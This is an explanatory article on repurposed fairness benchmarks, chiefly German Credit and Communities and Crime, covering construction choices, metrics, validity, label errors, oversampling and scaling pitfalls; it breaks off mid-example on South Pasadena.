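# Repurposed fairness benchmarks: German Credit, Communities and Crime, and invented protected attributes

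## What a repurposed fairness benchmark is

A repurposed fairness benchmark is a public table of data that was compiled for another purpose and then adapted for fairness research in machine learning. This research studies whether a program that makes predictions about people produces worse results for some groups than for others, and how to narrow the difference. Testing such a program requires a table with one row per person, an outcome to predict (such as whether a borrower repaid a loan) and a column that sorts people into groups. Most researchers use a public table instead of collecting their own data. They pick a column to stand for the groups, simplify the outcome and test their method on the result.

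German Credit is a typical case. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a table of 1,000 people who took loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with a label for whether each paid every instalment on time. Its compilers wanted to study computer-assisted credit decisions. Communities and Crime, another popular benchmark, has 1,994 rows, each representing a US community rather than a person. Its outcome is reported violent crime per head.

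### Why researchers reuse old tables

The column that sorts people into groups holds a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that a fairness measure uses to compare groups, usually because discrimination law covers it. The characteristics covered vary by place and by kind of decision. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared eight legal instruments and found that US fair-lending law and EU hiring law list age, but the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not. Of the eight, only the US lending rules list marital status.

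A fairness test needs a column of demographic labels. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compares methods on image data, uses explicit demographic labels as its main criterion for including a dataset. But such labels are scarce, partly because laws that protect the same people restrict collecting or using the data. The EU's data protection regulation generally bans the use of data on religion and health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about disability. Of the 36 tables Simson and colleagues examined, none recorded religion and only three recorded anything about disability or health.

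So researchers keep reusing the tables that do have groups. One reason is convenience. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023), from IBM Research, attributes the narrow choice to how hard it used to be to find suitable tables and to work out which column and which outcome mattered for fairness. Fabris and colleagues trace the status of the most popular tables to a few early, influential papers, which gave everyone after them a reason to test on the same data. They also credit these tables with coming from human processes, having protected attributes, and recording an outcome that is more common in some groups than in others, which leaves a gap to work on. A familiar table also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm.

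Fabris and colleagues found 226 datasets in 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once, while a handful were used widely. Hort and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found the same concentration in 324 papers with experiments, which used an average of 2.7 datasets each. These figures are dated, but two later counts suggest that the concentration persists. Simson and colleagues examined fairness papers from two 2023 conferences, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, covered 95 software engineering studies.

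| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, 2014 to June 2021 | Hort and colleagues, to 2022 | Simson and colleagues, 2023 only | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 249 | 13 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 166 | 8 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 97 | 4 | 37 |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | 42 | 5 | not listed |

Adult is an extract from a 1994 US census survey, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Unlike the others, it was assembled to look for racial bias in a risk-scoring tool, by the news organisation ProPublica. The same datasets appear near the top of each column, but the columns do not measure growth or decline, because the 558 articles include work on images and text, where nobody would use German Credit. In November 2026, *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), on how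 people can reverse a model's decision about them, drew 36 datasets from a shared library, including two versions of Communities and Crime and four of German Credit, counting a corrected edition.

The best reason to keep reusing the same table is that readers can see which of two methods did better on it. That comparison works only if both papers built the same benchmark from the table, and there are many ways to build one.

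### The construction, step by step

The work usually runs in the following order.

1. Choose a table. It needs an outcome that people care about, or at least one that can stand in for such an outcome.
2. Choose or create the groups. German Credit has an age column, and researchers cut it in different places. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, set people of 25 and under against everyone older. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets people between 25 and 60 against everyone younger or older, so a borrower of 70 changes sides. Where a table records no suitable attribute, some authors estimate one from other data about the same person, such as a name (an inferred group), and others simply assign one to the rows (an invented group).
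3. Cut the outcome into two classes. Adult's compilers put the line at $50,000 a year. For another income table, *Where to Intervene?* (2026) puts it at the median, about 38,000. The reason for cutting at all is mostly practical, since most fairness definitions, and the widely used AIF360 software, assume two outcomes and two groups.
4. Sample the rows. Authors drop incomplete rows, thin out a class to make it rare, or leave out small groups. COMPAS has six racial categories, and of 59 publications whose handling of them Simson and colleagues could reconstruct, 38 discarded some of the people. With an invented group, sampling can also create the bias: the author draws rows so that one group gets more of the bad outcome.
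5. Run the methods, typically with and without a fairness correction, and measure both accuracy and the gaps between groups.
6. Interpret the gaps.

Before any method runs, the author has decided who belongs to which group, what counts as a bad outcome and how often each group has that outcome.

### Outlier detection and the usual measures

Some of these benchmarks test outlier detectors rather than ordinary classifiers. A classifier learns from past cases with known answers, which an outlier detector typically doesn't have. The detector gives each row an outlier score, which is higher the more the row differs from the rest, and a person then inspects the rows with the highest scores. Banks use detectors this way to look for fraud. Detectors raise a fairness concern because members of a small group may look unusual just because the group is small. Checking a detector still requires known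 answers, but few tables mark their true outliers. Researchers therefore make an outlier label from an existing outcome by calling the rows in one class outliers and the rest inliers.

Most of the evaluation relies on four measures, all of which can be computed from a made-up example. Suppose a detector has ranked 20 bank customers from 1 (most ordinary) to 20 (most unusual).

| Group | Scores of the true outliers | Scores of the inliers |
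|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 20, 16 | 15, 11, 9, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| B (10 people) | 19, 17, 12, 8 | 18, 14, 13, 10, 7, 4 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here it is 20% (2 in 10) for A and 40% (4 in 10) for B. It describes the data and does not depend on the detector.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions, which for a detector means flags. If the bank flags the six highest scores, it flags three people from A and three from B, which is 30% of each group, so the gap is zero. Some work on detectors compares average scores instead, without using a threshold. The average is 8.8 for A and 12.2 for B, a gap of 3.4. Two common versions of the measure therefore give different results on whether there is a gap, even though the detector and the customers are the same.

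The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of true outliers that the detector finds. If A is the group, Y = 1 means a true outlier and Ŷ = 1 means a flag, the gap is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1). The detector's six flags include both outliers in group A but only two of the four in group B, so the gap is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier, regardless of their groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Six outliers and 14 inliers make 84 pairs, and the outlier has the higher score in 71 of them, so the AUC is about 0.85.

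A flawless detector would flag only the six true outliers, raising AUC to 1 and reducing the equal opportunity gap to zero. But it would flag 20% of A and 40% of B, creating a demographic parity gap of 20 points where the previous detector had none. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also compares false alarm rates. They consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. A perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity only if the base rates are equal. Setting a benchmark's base rates, by choosing a cutoff for the outcome or by sampling the rows, therefore also sets the demographic parity gap that a perfect method would show on it.

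The gaps are also more sensitive than the accuracy figures to how the data is prepared. Simson and colleagues compared how nine articles used one dataset, a Portuguese bank's record of sales calls, and found seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and cut. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. The rankings by F1 score, a measure of accuracy, were similar across combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means identical order, 0 no relation). The average correlation was only 0.04 when they ranked the models by the difference in true positive rates, also called the equal opportunity gap. The fairest model in one article's version of the data could be among the least fair in another's. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, probably because that measure uses every row, while the equal opportunity gap uses only rows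 whose actual label is positive. Group A above has only two outliers, so missing one would change its detection rate by 50 points.

### Construct validity, external validity and two kinds of claim

Even a gap that persisted under every reasonable cut would not show what differs between the groups. That is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight well but is a poor measure of fitness, because someone who takes up weightlifting may get fitter and heavier at once. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into this field from the social sciences, where much of what matters, such as socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly. Researchers measure something observable instead, and they have to defend the assumption that it can stand in for what they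 want to study. Their checks, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) tabulates, include whether the measurement agrees with other measurements of the same thing and whether it is picking up something else instead.

COMPAS has trouble with that last check. Its outcome goes by the name of reoffending, but as Fabris and colleagues note, it actually records new arrests, and those depend partly on where the police patrol. A model can then find true positives equally well in every racial group and be fair only with respect to arrests. Names can also drift in the retelling. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) describes the bad-risk class in German Credit as "credit denial", although the bank had granted every loan in the table. (German Credit has worse defects than that, some of them in the coding of its columns.)

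A result has external validity if it holds beyond the data used to obtain it. In the Adult dataset, for example, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hort and colleagues cite work showing that the measured fairness of models, and of the methods meant to correct them, changes with this income threshold, so a success at one threshold may not carry over to another.

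How valid a benchmark needs to be depends on the claim it is used to support. That claim may be about a method, such as that it reduces a particular gap, or about a domain, such as that there is discrimination in lending, policing, or hiring.

A benchmark needs little realism to support a claim about a method. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, started from 105 ordinary prediction tasks and kept 21. In each, they picked numeric columns to serve as the protected attribute, choosing ones that helped predict the outcome and were related to other columns, so that deleting them would not remove their influence. They state that these columns need not be sensitive in any legal or social sense. This suits their purpose, because they can test whether the average prediction varies with a column regardless of what the column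 means. They also use Communities and Crime, where the demographic data are real. Because its rows are communities and its outcome is reported crime, they call the exercise a methodological audit and make no claim about individuals or causes. These tests cannot show whether the method would do as well on groups that matter, which is a question of external validity.

A claim about discrimination requires groups that correspond to real ones, an outcome variable that measures what its name suggests, and rows that represent the people the claim is about. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism about sweeping real-world conclusions drawn from the popular tables. For example, Le Quy and colleagues report that 42.1% of the borrowers aged 25 or under in German Credit were bad risks, against 27.2% of the older ones, and conclude that "there is a discrimination on the age of customers". These percentages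 are base rates. They show that younger borrowers in this table fell behind on their loans more often, but not whether the bank treated young applicants differently from everyone else.

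## Checking the German Credit data

The difference between younger and older borrowers in German Credit describes 1,000 particular loans, so a careful user would first ask where those loans came from. Fabris and colleagues trace them to Walter Häußler, who used them in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated credit decisions. Häußler described the lender as a regional bank in southern Germany. Hypo Bank fits that description and Häußler was affiliated with it, so Fabris and colleagues conclude that the loans were most likely Hypo Bank's. The data then passed through Hans Hofmann at the University of Hamburg and, probably, a European research project called Statlog. They reached the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of test data, in November 1994. Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, a website that distributes fairness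 data, instead credits the table to SCHUFA, the German credit rating agency.

### A sample with too many bad loans

The table has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, where "bad" covers anything from a late instalment to outright default. The bank's own mix was different. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, describes a stratified sample with bad loans heavily oversampled. In other words, the compilers drew good and bad loans separately and took far more of the bad ones than their natural share. This gives a program more bad loans to learn from, but it also changes every base rate in the table. (Authors who relabel the bad loans as outliers often thin them out again, which changes the rates a second time.)

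The release does not give the bank's real rate of bad loans. If it was 5%, each good loan in the table would stand for about eight times as many loans at the bank as each bad one, and the comparison by age would look quite different.

| Age | Bad loans | Good loans | Bad share in the table | Bad share if 5% of all loans went bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 80 | 110 | 42.1% | 8.2% |
| Over 25 | 220 | 590 | 27.2% | 4.4% |
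| Gap | | | 14.9 points | 3.8 points |

The last column assumes that the compilers ignored age when they drew the sample. The 5% rate is invented, but any low rate would shrink the gap in a similar way. The demographic parity gap of a perfect predictor would also shrink, from about 15 points to about 4, but the ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's would rise from 1.5 to 1.9.

The oversampling also changes whether it costs less to lend to everyone or to nobody. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the original release, includes a cost matrix in which accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as turning away a good one. With the table's mix, lending to everyone would cost 1,500 units (300 × 5) and lending to nobody would cost 700. With 5% bad loans, lending to 1,000 people would cost 250 and refusing them all would cost 950.

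The costs matter for fairness results because they determine how strict a lender should be. Under this matrix, a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above five in six, or about 83%. A program that uses the usual 50% threshold accepts many more people, and the gaps between groups change with the threshold. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) reports 75% accuracy at the 50% threshold and argues for a much higher threshold. That accuracy is only five percentage points above the 70% achieved by calling everyone in the table a good risk.

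### Why the table cannot show who was refused

The table includes only people a clerk had already judged creditworthy and leaves out those the clerk turned away. This problem is called selective labels, because outcomes exist only for people who passed an earlier decision. Papers often obscure this selection by calling the borrowers applicants, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) does. Häußler knew about the problem, according to Fabris and colleagues, but a representative sample would have required the bank to lend to everyone who asked.

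Selective labels can make discrimination against one group look like discrimination against another. Suppose that 100 young people and 100 older people apply for loans. In each group, 60 applicants are safe, and 3 of those would fall behind on their payments. The other 40 are risky, and 20 of those would fall behind. The bank lends to all the older applicants but only to the safe young ones. In its records, 3 of 60 young borrowers fell behind (5%), against 23 of 100 older ones (23%). A fairness researcher using these records would find that older people had the worse outcomes, even though the bank had refused 40 young people for a level of risk it accepted in older applicants.

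In German Credit, younger borrowers had worse repayment outcomes. The table fits three explanations. The bank may have applied one standard to everyone while young people were riskier, or it may have been more lenient with young people. It may also have been stricter with them, but not enough to offset a higher risk.

The same selection affects any model trained on the table. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, describe an earlier argument that training on accepted borrowers leads scoring models to overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. In the example above, a model trained on only the 60 safe young borrowers would predict that young applicants in general are just as safe. Fabris and colleagues point out that selection matters less if the model is used to check loans that a clerk has already approved, because the table does represent those borrowers.

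Kanubala, Valera and Gupta observe in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* that the bank's decision includes the size and length of a loan as well as whether to grant it, although researchers usually feed these terms into their models as if they were facts about the borrower, like age or income. If the bank offered one group worse terms, those terms could cause some of the missed payments. A model would then learn that people with such loans are bad risks, and its seemingly ordinary predictions would repeat the original unfairness.

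### Labels that mean something else

In 2019 Ulrike Grömping of the Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin published *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, a report documenting serious errors in the 1994 release. Most of the errors are in the code table, which explains what each code in the data means. Some of the 1994 labels are nearly the opposite of the correct ones. Grömping also produced a corrected release, and the *German Credit Data* in at least one package for the statistical language R, rchallenge, now follows it.

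| Column | Code | Label in the 1994 release | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | A14 | No checking account | Balance of 200 marks or more |
| Credit history | A34 | Critical account, or loans elsewhere | Repaid all loans at this bank on time |
| Housing | A152 | Owns home | Rents home |
| Property | A121 | Real estate | None, or unknown |
| Foreign worker | A201 | Yes | No |

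A wrong label in the documentation doesn't change what a program learns or how accurate it is, because the program receives the code A152 for the same people whether they are described as owners or tenants. So Fabris and colleagues consider most of these errors harmless for someone who only wants to evaluate a method. The errors become harmful when someone interprets the result. For example, a tool that explains a model's decisions could list the absence of a checking account as a factor in the decision about a borrower with a healthy balance. Fabris and colleagues therefore advise against using the 1994 release for research on explanations.

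The foreign-worker column has led to wrong conclusions. Under the 1994 labels, more than 95% of the borrowers at a regional German bank would be foreign workers. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) proposes a fairness test that estimates how people would fare if they belonged to a different group but were otherwise the same. The paper estimates that 69% of foreign workers in German Credit have good credit, compared with 89% of the people it takes to be citizens. It also estimates that 84% of the foreign workers would have good credit if they were citizens, and suggests that there may be discrimination.

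The labels are the wrong way round. If more than 95% of the borrowers were German and 89% of those were good risks, at least 84% of the whole table would be good risks, but only 70% are. The group at 69% must therefore be the German majority, and the group at 89% must be the foreign workers, of whom there are fewer than 50. Their good record could be chance in such a small group, or the bank may have lent only to exceptionally safe foreign workers. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) also reports that foreign workers have a disproportionately low chance of counting as good risks, probably because of the same reversed code.

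The loan amounts have a different defect. The corrected release describes them as the result of a monotonic transformation, which means someone replaced the real amounts with other numbers in the same order. The type of transformation is unknown. A method that uses only the order of the values, such as a decision tree, loses almost nothing. But a borrower listed at 4,000 marks did not necessarily borrow twice as much as one listed at 2,000, and nobody can use the column to calculate what the bank earned or lost.

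Users have also misunderstood the data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), which uses a preprocessed copy, describes the job column as the number of jobs a person has (none, one, or more than one). The column records the level of the job, from unskilled work to management.

### Which borrowers were women?

The most damaging error for fairness research is in the column that combines sex with marital status. The 1994 code table assigns each code to one sex, but in the corrected table, A92, the most important code for fairness research, covers both sexes. The table below compares both versions with the mapping in the AIF360 software.

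| Code | Borrowers | Label in the 1994 release | Corrected label | Sex in AIF360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | 50 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | Male |
| A92 | 310 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man | Female |
| A93 | 548 | Man, single | Man, married or widowed | Male |
| A94 | 92 | Man, married or widowed | Woman, single | Male |
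| A95 | 0 | Woman, single | Not used | Female |

AIF360's female group therefore consists of 310 people, none of whom is known for certain to be a woman. Only the 92 borrowers in A94 are certain to be women, and AIF360 counts them all as men. A second R package, LinRegInteractive, supports the corrected reading, since its *creditdata* has a single category for divorced women and single men.

AIF360 has the right sex for 908 of the 1,000 borrowers if everyone in A92 is a woman, and for 598 if everyone in A92 is a single man. Labelling every borrower male would give a result in the same range, and AIF360's mapping is more accurate than that only if more than half of the people in A92 are women. The data cannot show whether they are, because women and single men share that code.

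Two papers have drawn opposite conclusions from these rows. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) reports that women are 27% more likely than men to have a bad credit score. With 310 supposed women, 690 supposed men and 300 bad loans, this works out at about 35% of women and 28% of men. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* suggests a possible bias against men, giving predicted rates of good credit of 72% for women and 65% for men, or bad credit rates of 28% and 35%. These are the same two numbers with the sexes swapped, so the papers appear to have attached opposite sexes to the same groups of rows. Both found a difference between A92 and everyone else, which reflects an unknown mixture of sex and marital status.

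The mixture can also create misleading links with other columns. Le Quy and colleagues found a direct statistical connection between sex and age in German Credit, and asked whether making a model fair by age would also make it fair by sex. Single men tend to be young, so if many people in A92 are single men, part of the connection may be between age and being single.

Fabris and colleagues recommend not using sex from this table at all, and Grömping's correction has been public since 2019, but the old mapping is still in use, largely because software applies it automatically. AIF360 still lists sex among the default protected attributes for the dataset. Another toolkit, Responsibly, also splits the combined column into sex and marital status. Its published code overwrites the checking account data by giving the marital status column the same name as the checking account column. Two papers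 from 2025 continue the practice. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports 690 men and 310 women, which is the split that the faulty mapping produces, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses both sex and foreign-worker status as protected attributes.

### The cut at 25

Age is the usual alternative to sex. The column gives it in years, so it needs no decoding, but somebody has to choose a cutoff, usually 25. Both AIF360 and Responsibly cite a 2009 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, *Classifying without discriminating*, but their rules differ slightly. One AIF360 loader counts 25-year-olds as young and another counts them as old, though both cite the same paper.

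Kozodoi and colleagues report that Kamiran and Calders found the greatest disparate impact (the largest difference in outcomes between the groups) when they split the borrowers at age 25. Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues still justify this cutoff in *FairContrast* (2025) by its high potential for discriminatory impact. According to these later accounts, the cutoff came from searching the data for the age at which the groups differed most, not from the law or bank policy.

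Kamiran and Calders had a reason to want a large difference, since they were developing methods to remove one. Their later paper, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), uses "discrimination" for both a model's demographic parity gap and the difference in base rates in the data, which here is 14.9 points. In the same paper, deleting the protected attribute removed little of the model's gap. A decision tree trained on German Credit had a gap of 11.09 points with that column and 9.32 points without it, because other columns carry much of the same information.

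Choosing the age cut with the largest gap inflates the benchmark's bias in two ways, the first of which is chance. If age had nothing to do with repayment, a cut fixed in advance would be as likely to favour the young as the old, and its average gap over many samples would be zero. But a researcher who tried every age from 20 to 60 would almost always find a cut at which the young did noticeably worse in that particular sample, and keeping that cut would make a chance difference look like a real one. The gap at 25 is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not entirely due to chance. Even so, a new sample of loans from the same bank would probably show a smaller gap at 25.

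The other way applies if repayment really varies with age, rather than by chance. Some ways of dividing the borrowers by age will then show a larger difference than others, and the search picks the one with the largest. Other papers have grouped the same borrowers differently.

| Age groups | Share of good risks | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or under; over 25 (Le Quy and colleagues) | 57.9%; 72.8% | 14.9 points |
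| Under 25 or over 60; 25 to 60 (*Debiasing Credit Scoring*) | 63.4%; 71.6% | 8.2 points |
| 19 to 37; 38 to 56; 57 to 75 (*Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*) | 68%; 75%; 72% | 7 points |

The last row gives a model's predictions rather than actual outcomes. The middle row comes from *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), with its headings corrected here. The printed headings would mean that only 194 borrowers were between 25 and 60 and that 700 loans were bad. Moving the 25-year-olds into the older group and the over-60s out of it nearly halves the gap.

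That difference is enough to change whether the data passes the "80 percent rule". Under this rule of thumb, which Kozodoi and colleagues discuss, the less favoured group should receive good outcomes at no less than 80% of the other group's rate. The ratio is 79.5% with the cut at 25, which narrowly fails, and 89% with the grouping in the middle row, which passes comfortably. How an author expresses the gap also matters. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* reports that borrowers under 26 were 21% less likely to have a good rating, which is the same 14.9-point gap stated as a proportion.

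Credit law offers little support for dividing borrowers at age 25. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) cites US law as the reason for protecting age, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 never applied to these German loans, and it covers any applicant old enough to sign a contract. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives special protection to applicants aged 62 or over. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them. A lender may therefore sometimes score young people lower for being young, even though the benchmark treats them as the disadvantaged group. German Credit has only 51 borrowers aged 60 or over, and the usual cut puts all of them in the favoured group.

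The age threshold of 25 has also been used on other data. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) applies it to customers of a Romanian bank, although an analysis of that bank's own data suggested a split at 23. The paper keeps 25 so that readers can compare the results with earlier work. Choosing the threshold in advance also avoids fitting it to chance patterns in the new sample. But it means the paper classifies Romanian customers as young using a threshold that came from one search through West German loans from the 1970s.

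Researchers can avoid choosing a single age cutoff by using methods that don't need two groups. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* keeps age continuous, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses four bands with boundaries at 30, 40 and 50. Researchers still have to choose the boundaries of the bands, but round numbers are less likely to have been picked for the size of the gap they produce.

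### Reasons to keep using it

Despite these problems, Elstner and Potthast (2026) chose German Credit for *Representation Fidelity* because it involves one real decision and a manageable number of columns. They study whether the data a bank holds about people match the way those people would describe themselves. To build a test, they generated 30,000 artificial self-descriptions from the table's rows and had experts mark where a description and its row disagreed. They argue that the age of the data and the excess of bad loans matter less for this task than for credit scoring. This is a fair argument, since comparing a row with a description doesn't depend on how many borrowers defaulted.

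They also say that the columns have a "clear encoding", but this defence is weaker. Their task depends more than most fairness tests on what the columns mean. A self-description written from the 1994 labels would describe a married man in A93 as single and a tenant as a homeowner. The description would match the row, but both would be wrong about the borrower. The corrected release avoids most of these errors and has the same number of rows, so there is little reason to start a new project with the old one.

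German Credit is easier to justify when the purpose is to show that something can happen. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) use it as their opening example of a conflict between two ways of judging lending policies. Policies that offered the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when judged by the lender's profit and the borrowers' welfare. One realistic dataset is enough to show that the two approaches can disagree, but a sample with an artificial share of bad loans is a poor guide to how much they disagree at an actual bank.

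Some researchers have moved further from the original data by turning the table into a network. Zhang (2024), in *German Credit*, describes a version in which each client is a node and clients with similar credit accounts are connected. The task is still to predict credit risk, with gender as the protected attribute. Researchers use such data to test graph neural networks, which base predictions about a person partly on the people connected to them. In a social network, the connections can contain information that no individual's record has, such as who knows whom. Here the connections come from the clients' own records, and the clients had no known relationship with each other. A stricter or looser definition of "similar" would produce a different network from the same 1,000 people.

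This matters for fairness because graph methods can amplify differences between groups when members of a group connect mainly with each other. In the German Credit network, the amount of such clustering depends on the similarity rule, so the choice of rule partly determines how much of the problem a method has to solve. If the network takes gender from the 1994 codes, the two groups are A92 and everyone else.

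## Checking the Communities and Crime data

Communities and Crime covers places instead of people, so its race columns describe the make-up of a whole town or city. Its documentation is much better than that of German Credit, which leaves it unclear who some of the borrowers were. Researchers have still misread the numbers, mostly because a value of 0.5 rarely means 50%.

### Three government sources

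Michael Redmond, a computer scientist at La Salle University, assembled the data from three sources: the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments, and the FBI's crime figures for 1995 (Redmond, 2009, *Communities and Crime*). The census supplied the columns on income, housing, family life and race, and the police survey supplied those on staffing, budgets and the racial make-up of each force. The outcome is the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults per 100,000 residents, taken from the FBI figures.

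Redmond intended the table for regression, which means predicting a number rather than a class. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), it has so many columns because it was meant for testing algorithms that select columns or learn how to weight them. Redmond chose anything with a plausible link to crime, which produced 122 predictors, including median rent, the share of homes without a telephone, and the race columns.

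A second release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), keeps the original figures and has 2,215 rows. Its smallest community has 10,005 residents and its largest, New York, has 7.3 million. Half of the communities have fewer than 23,000. Each community gets one row, so a fairness measure that averages over rows gives a town of 10,005 people the same weight as New York.

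### Missing police data and missing places

The police survey covered every department with at least 100 officers but only a random sample of the smaller ones. As a result, 22 police columns are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities, or 84%.

A researcher can drop either the rows with missing values or the columns that contain them. Dropping the rows leaves 319 communities, with a much larger share of big cities than the full table. Most researchers, including Le Quy and colleagues, drop the columns instead, and the copy of the table in the R package fairml also leaves them out. This keeps the small towns but removes nearly all the information about policing, including the number of officers per head and how closely the force's racial makeup matches the community's. A researcher would need those columns to study whether recorded crime depends on how heavily the police patrol a place.

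One police column, the share of officers in drug units, remains after this cleaning, although it should not. It has no blanks, but it is 0 in rows such as the one for South Pasadena, California, where all the other police-survey columns are blank. These zeros almost certainly mean "no data", not "no drug officers". Because the survey covered all the large departments, a model could use this column as a rough sign of whether a place has a large police force. fairml removes the 22 columns with blanks and keeps this one.

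Redmond left other communities out of the scaled table altogether. Some states had a dispute about how to count rapes, so places there had no usable figure, and their violent crime totals, which include rape, were wrong too. Many of these places were in the Midwest, including many in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The unscaled release has 221 more rows, apparently because it keeps these places and leaves their violent crime totals blank.

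About a tenth of the communities, concentrated in one region, are therefore missing from the version that most fairness papers use. Any comparison of Black and white communities leaves out much of three states, and the data does not show whether this widens or narrows the gap between them. A researcher who needs those places could use the unscaled release and predict another crime. That release has 18 possible outcomes, including separate counts of robberies and burglaries.

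### Crimes known to the police

The FBI compiles its figures from police department reports, so they leave out crimes such as assaults when nobody reports them or officers do not record them.

Suppose two towns of 100,000 people each have 1,000 assaults in a year. Victims report half of them in one town and 80% in the other. The recorded rates would be 500 and 800 per 100,000, although the towns are equally violent. If willingness to report crime varies with a town's racial make-up, perhaps because some residents distrust the police, the error in the recorded rates will correlate with the race columns. The correlation could be positive or negative, because heavier policing might lead officers to record more of the crime that occurs.

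The population figures add another distortion. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the FBI considers it over-simplistic to evaluate communities with this data, partly because of visitors. Crimes by and against visitors to a resort or city centre count towards its total, but the rate divides that total by the number of residents.

The outcome is the number of violent crimes the police knew about in a place, and it also doesn't record the race of offenders or victims. Researchers compare that number with the racial make-up of the people living there.

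### How the scaling works

The popular version of the table does not contain percentages, dollars or crime rates. Redmond converted every numeric column to a scale from 0 to 1, one column at a time. In effect, the conversion is:

scaled value = (original value − low) / (high − low)

Low and high are normally the smallest and largest values in the column. Redmond capped the scale at three standard deviations from the mean so that a few extreme places would not squeeze the rest into a narrow range. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are.) Values beyond the cap become 1.00 if they are above the mean and 0 if they are below it.

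The means and standard deviations in the unscaled release make it possible to work out roughly what the scaled race columns mean.

| Column | Mean | Standard deviation | Share that becomes 0 | Share that becomes 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.3% | 14.2 | 0% | 52% or more |
| White | 84.0% | 16.4 | 35% or less | 99.6% |
| Asian | 2.7% | 4.5 | About 0% | 16% or more |
| Hispanic | 8.0% | 14.6 | 0.1% or less | 52% or more |

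Three standard deviations above the mean would be 133% for the white column, so its scale ends at the highest observed value instead. The conversions are approximate because the unscaled statistics include the extra 221 communities, but they reproduce the published medians of all four scaled columns to within 0.01.

The same number therefore means different things in different columns. A value of 0.50 is about 26% in the Black column, 67% in the white column and 8% in the Asian column. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns against comparing columns for this reason, and gives the example of average income for white and Black residents. In a community with a value of 0.30 in both income columns, average income would be about $14,500 a year per person for white residents and about $11,800 for Black residents.

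Readers can mistake a column's values for percentages. Le Quy and colleagues split the column for children living with two parents at 0.5 and describe the communities below the cut as places where less than 50% of children live with two parents. A value of 0.5 in that column actually corresponds to about 64%.

### The largest-group rule

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, sort the communities into four groups to test a fairness correction for outlier detectors. They label each community by whichever column has the largest value among those for the Black, white, Asian and Hispanic shares of the population. These columns are scaled, and according to the documentation their values can't be compared with each other. The method would be a reasonable way to describe a place if the columns held real percentages.

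South Pasadena, a small city near Los Angeles, shows what can go wrong.

| Column | Scaled value | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.54 | 70% |
| Asian | 1.00 | 16% to 27% |
| Hispanic | 0.25 | 13% |
| Black | 0.06 | 3% |

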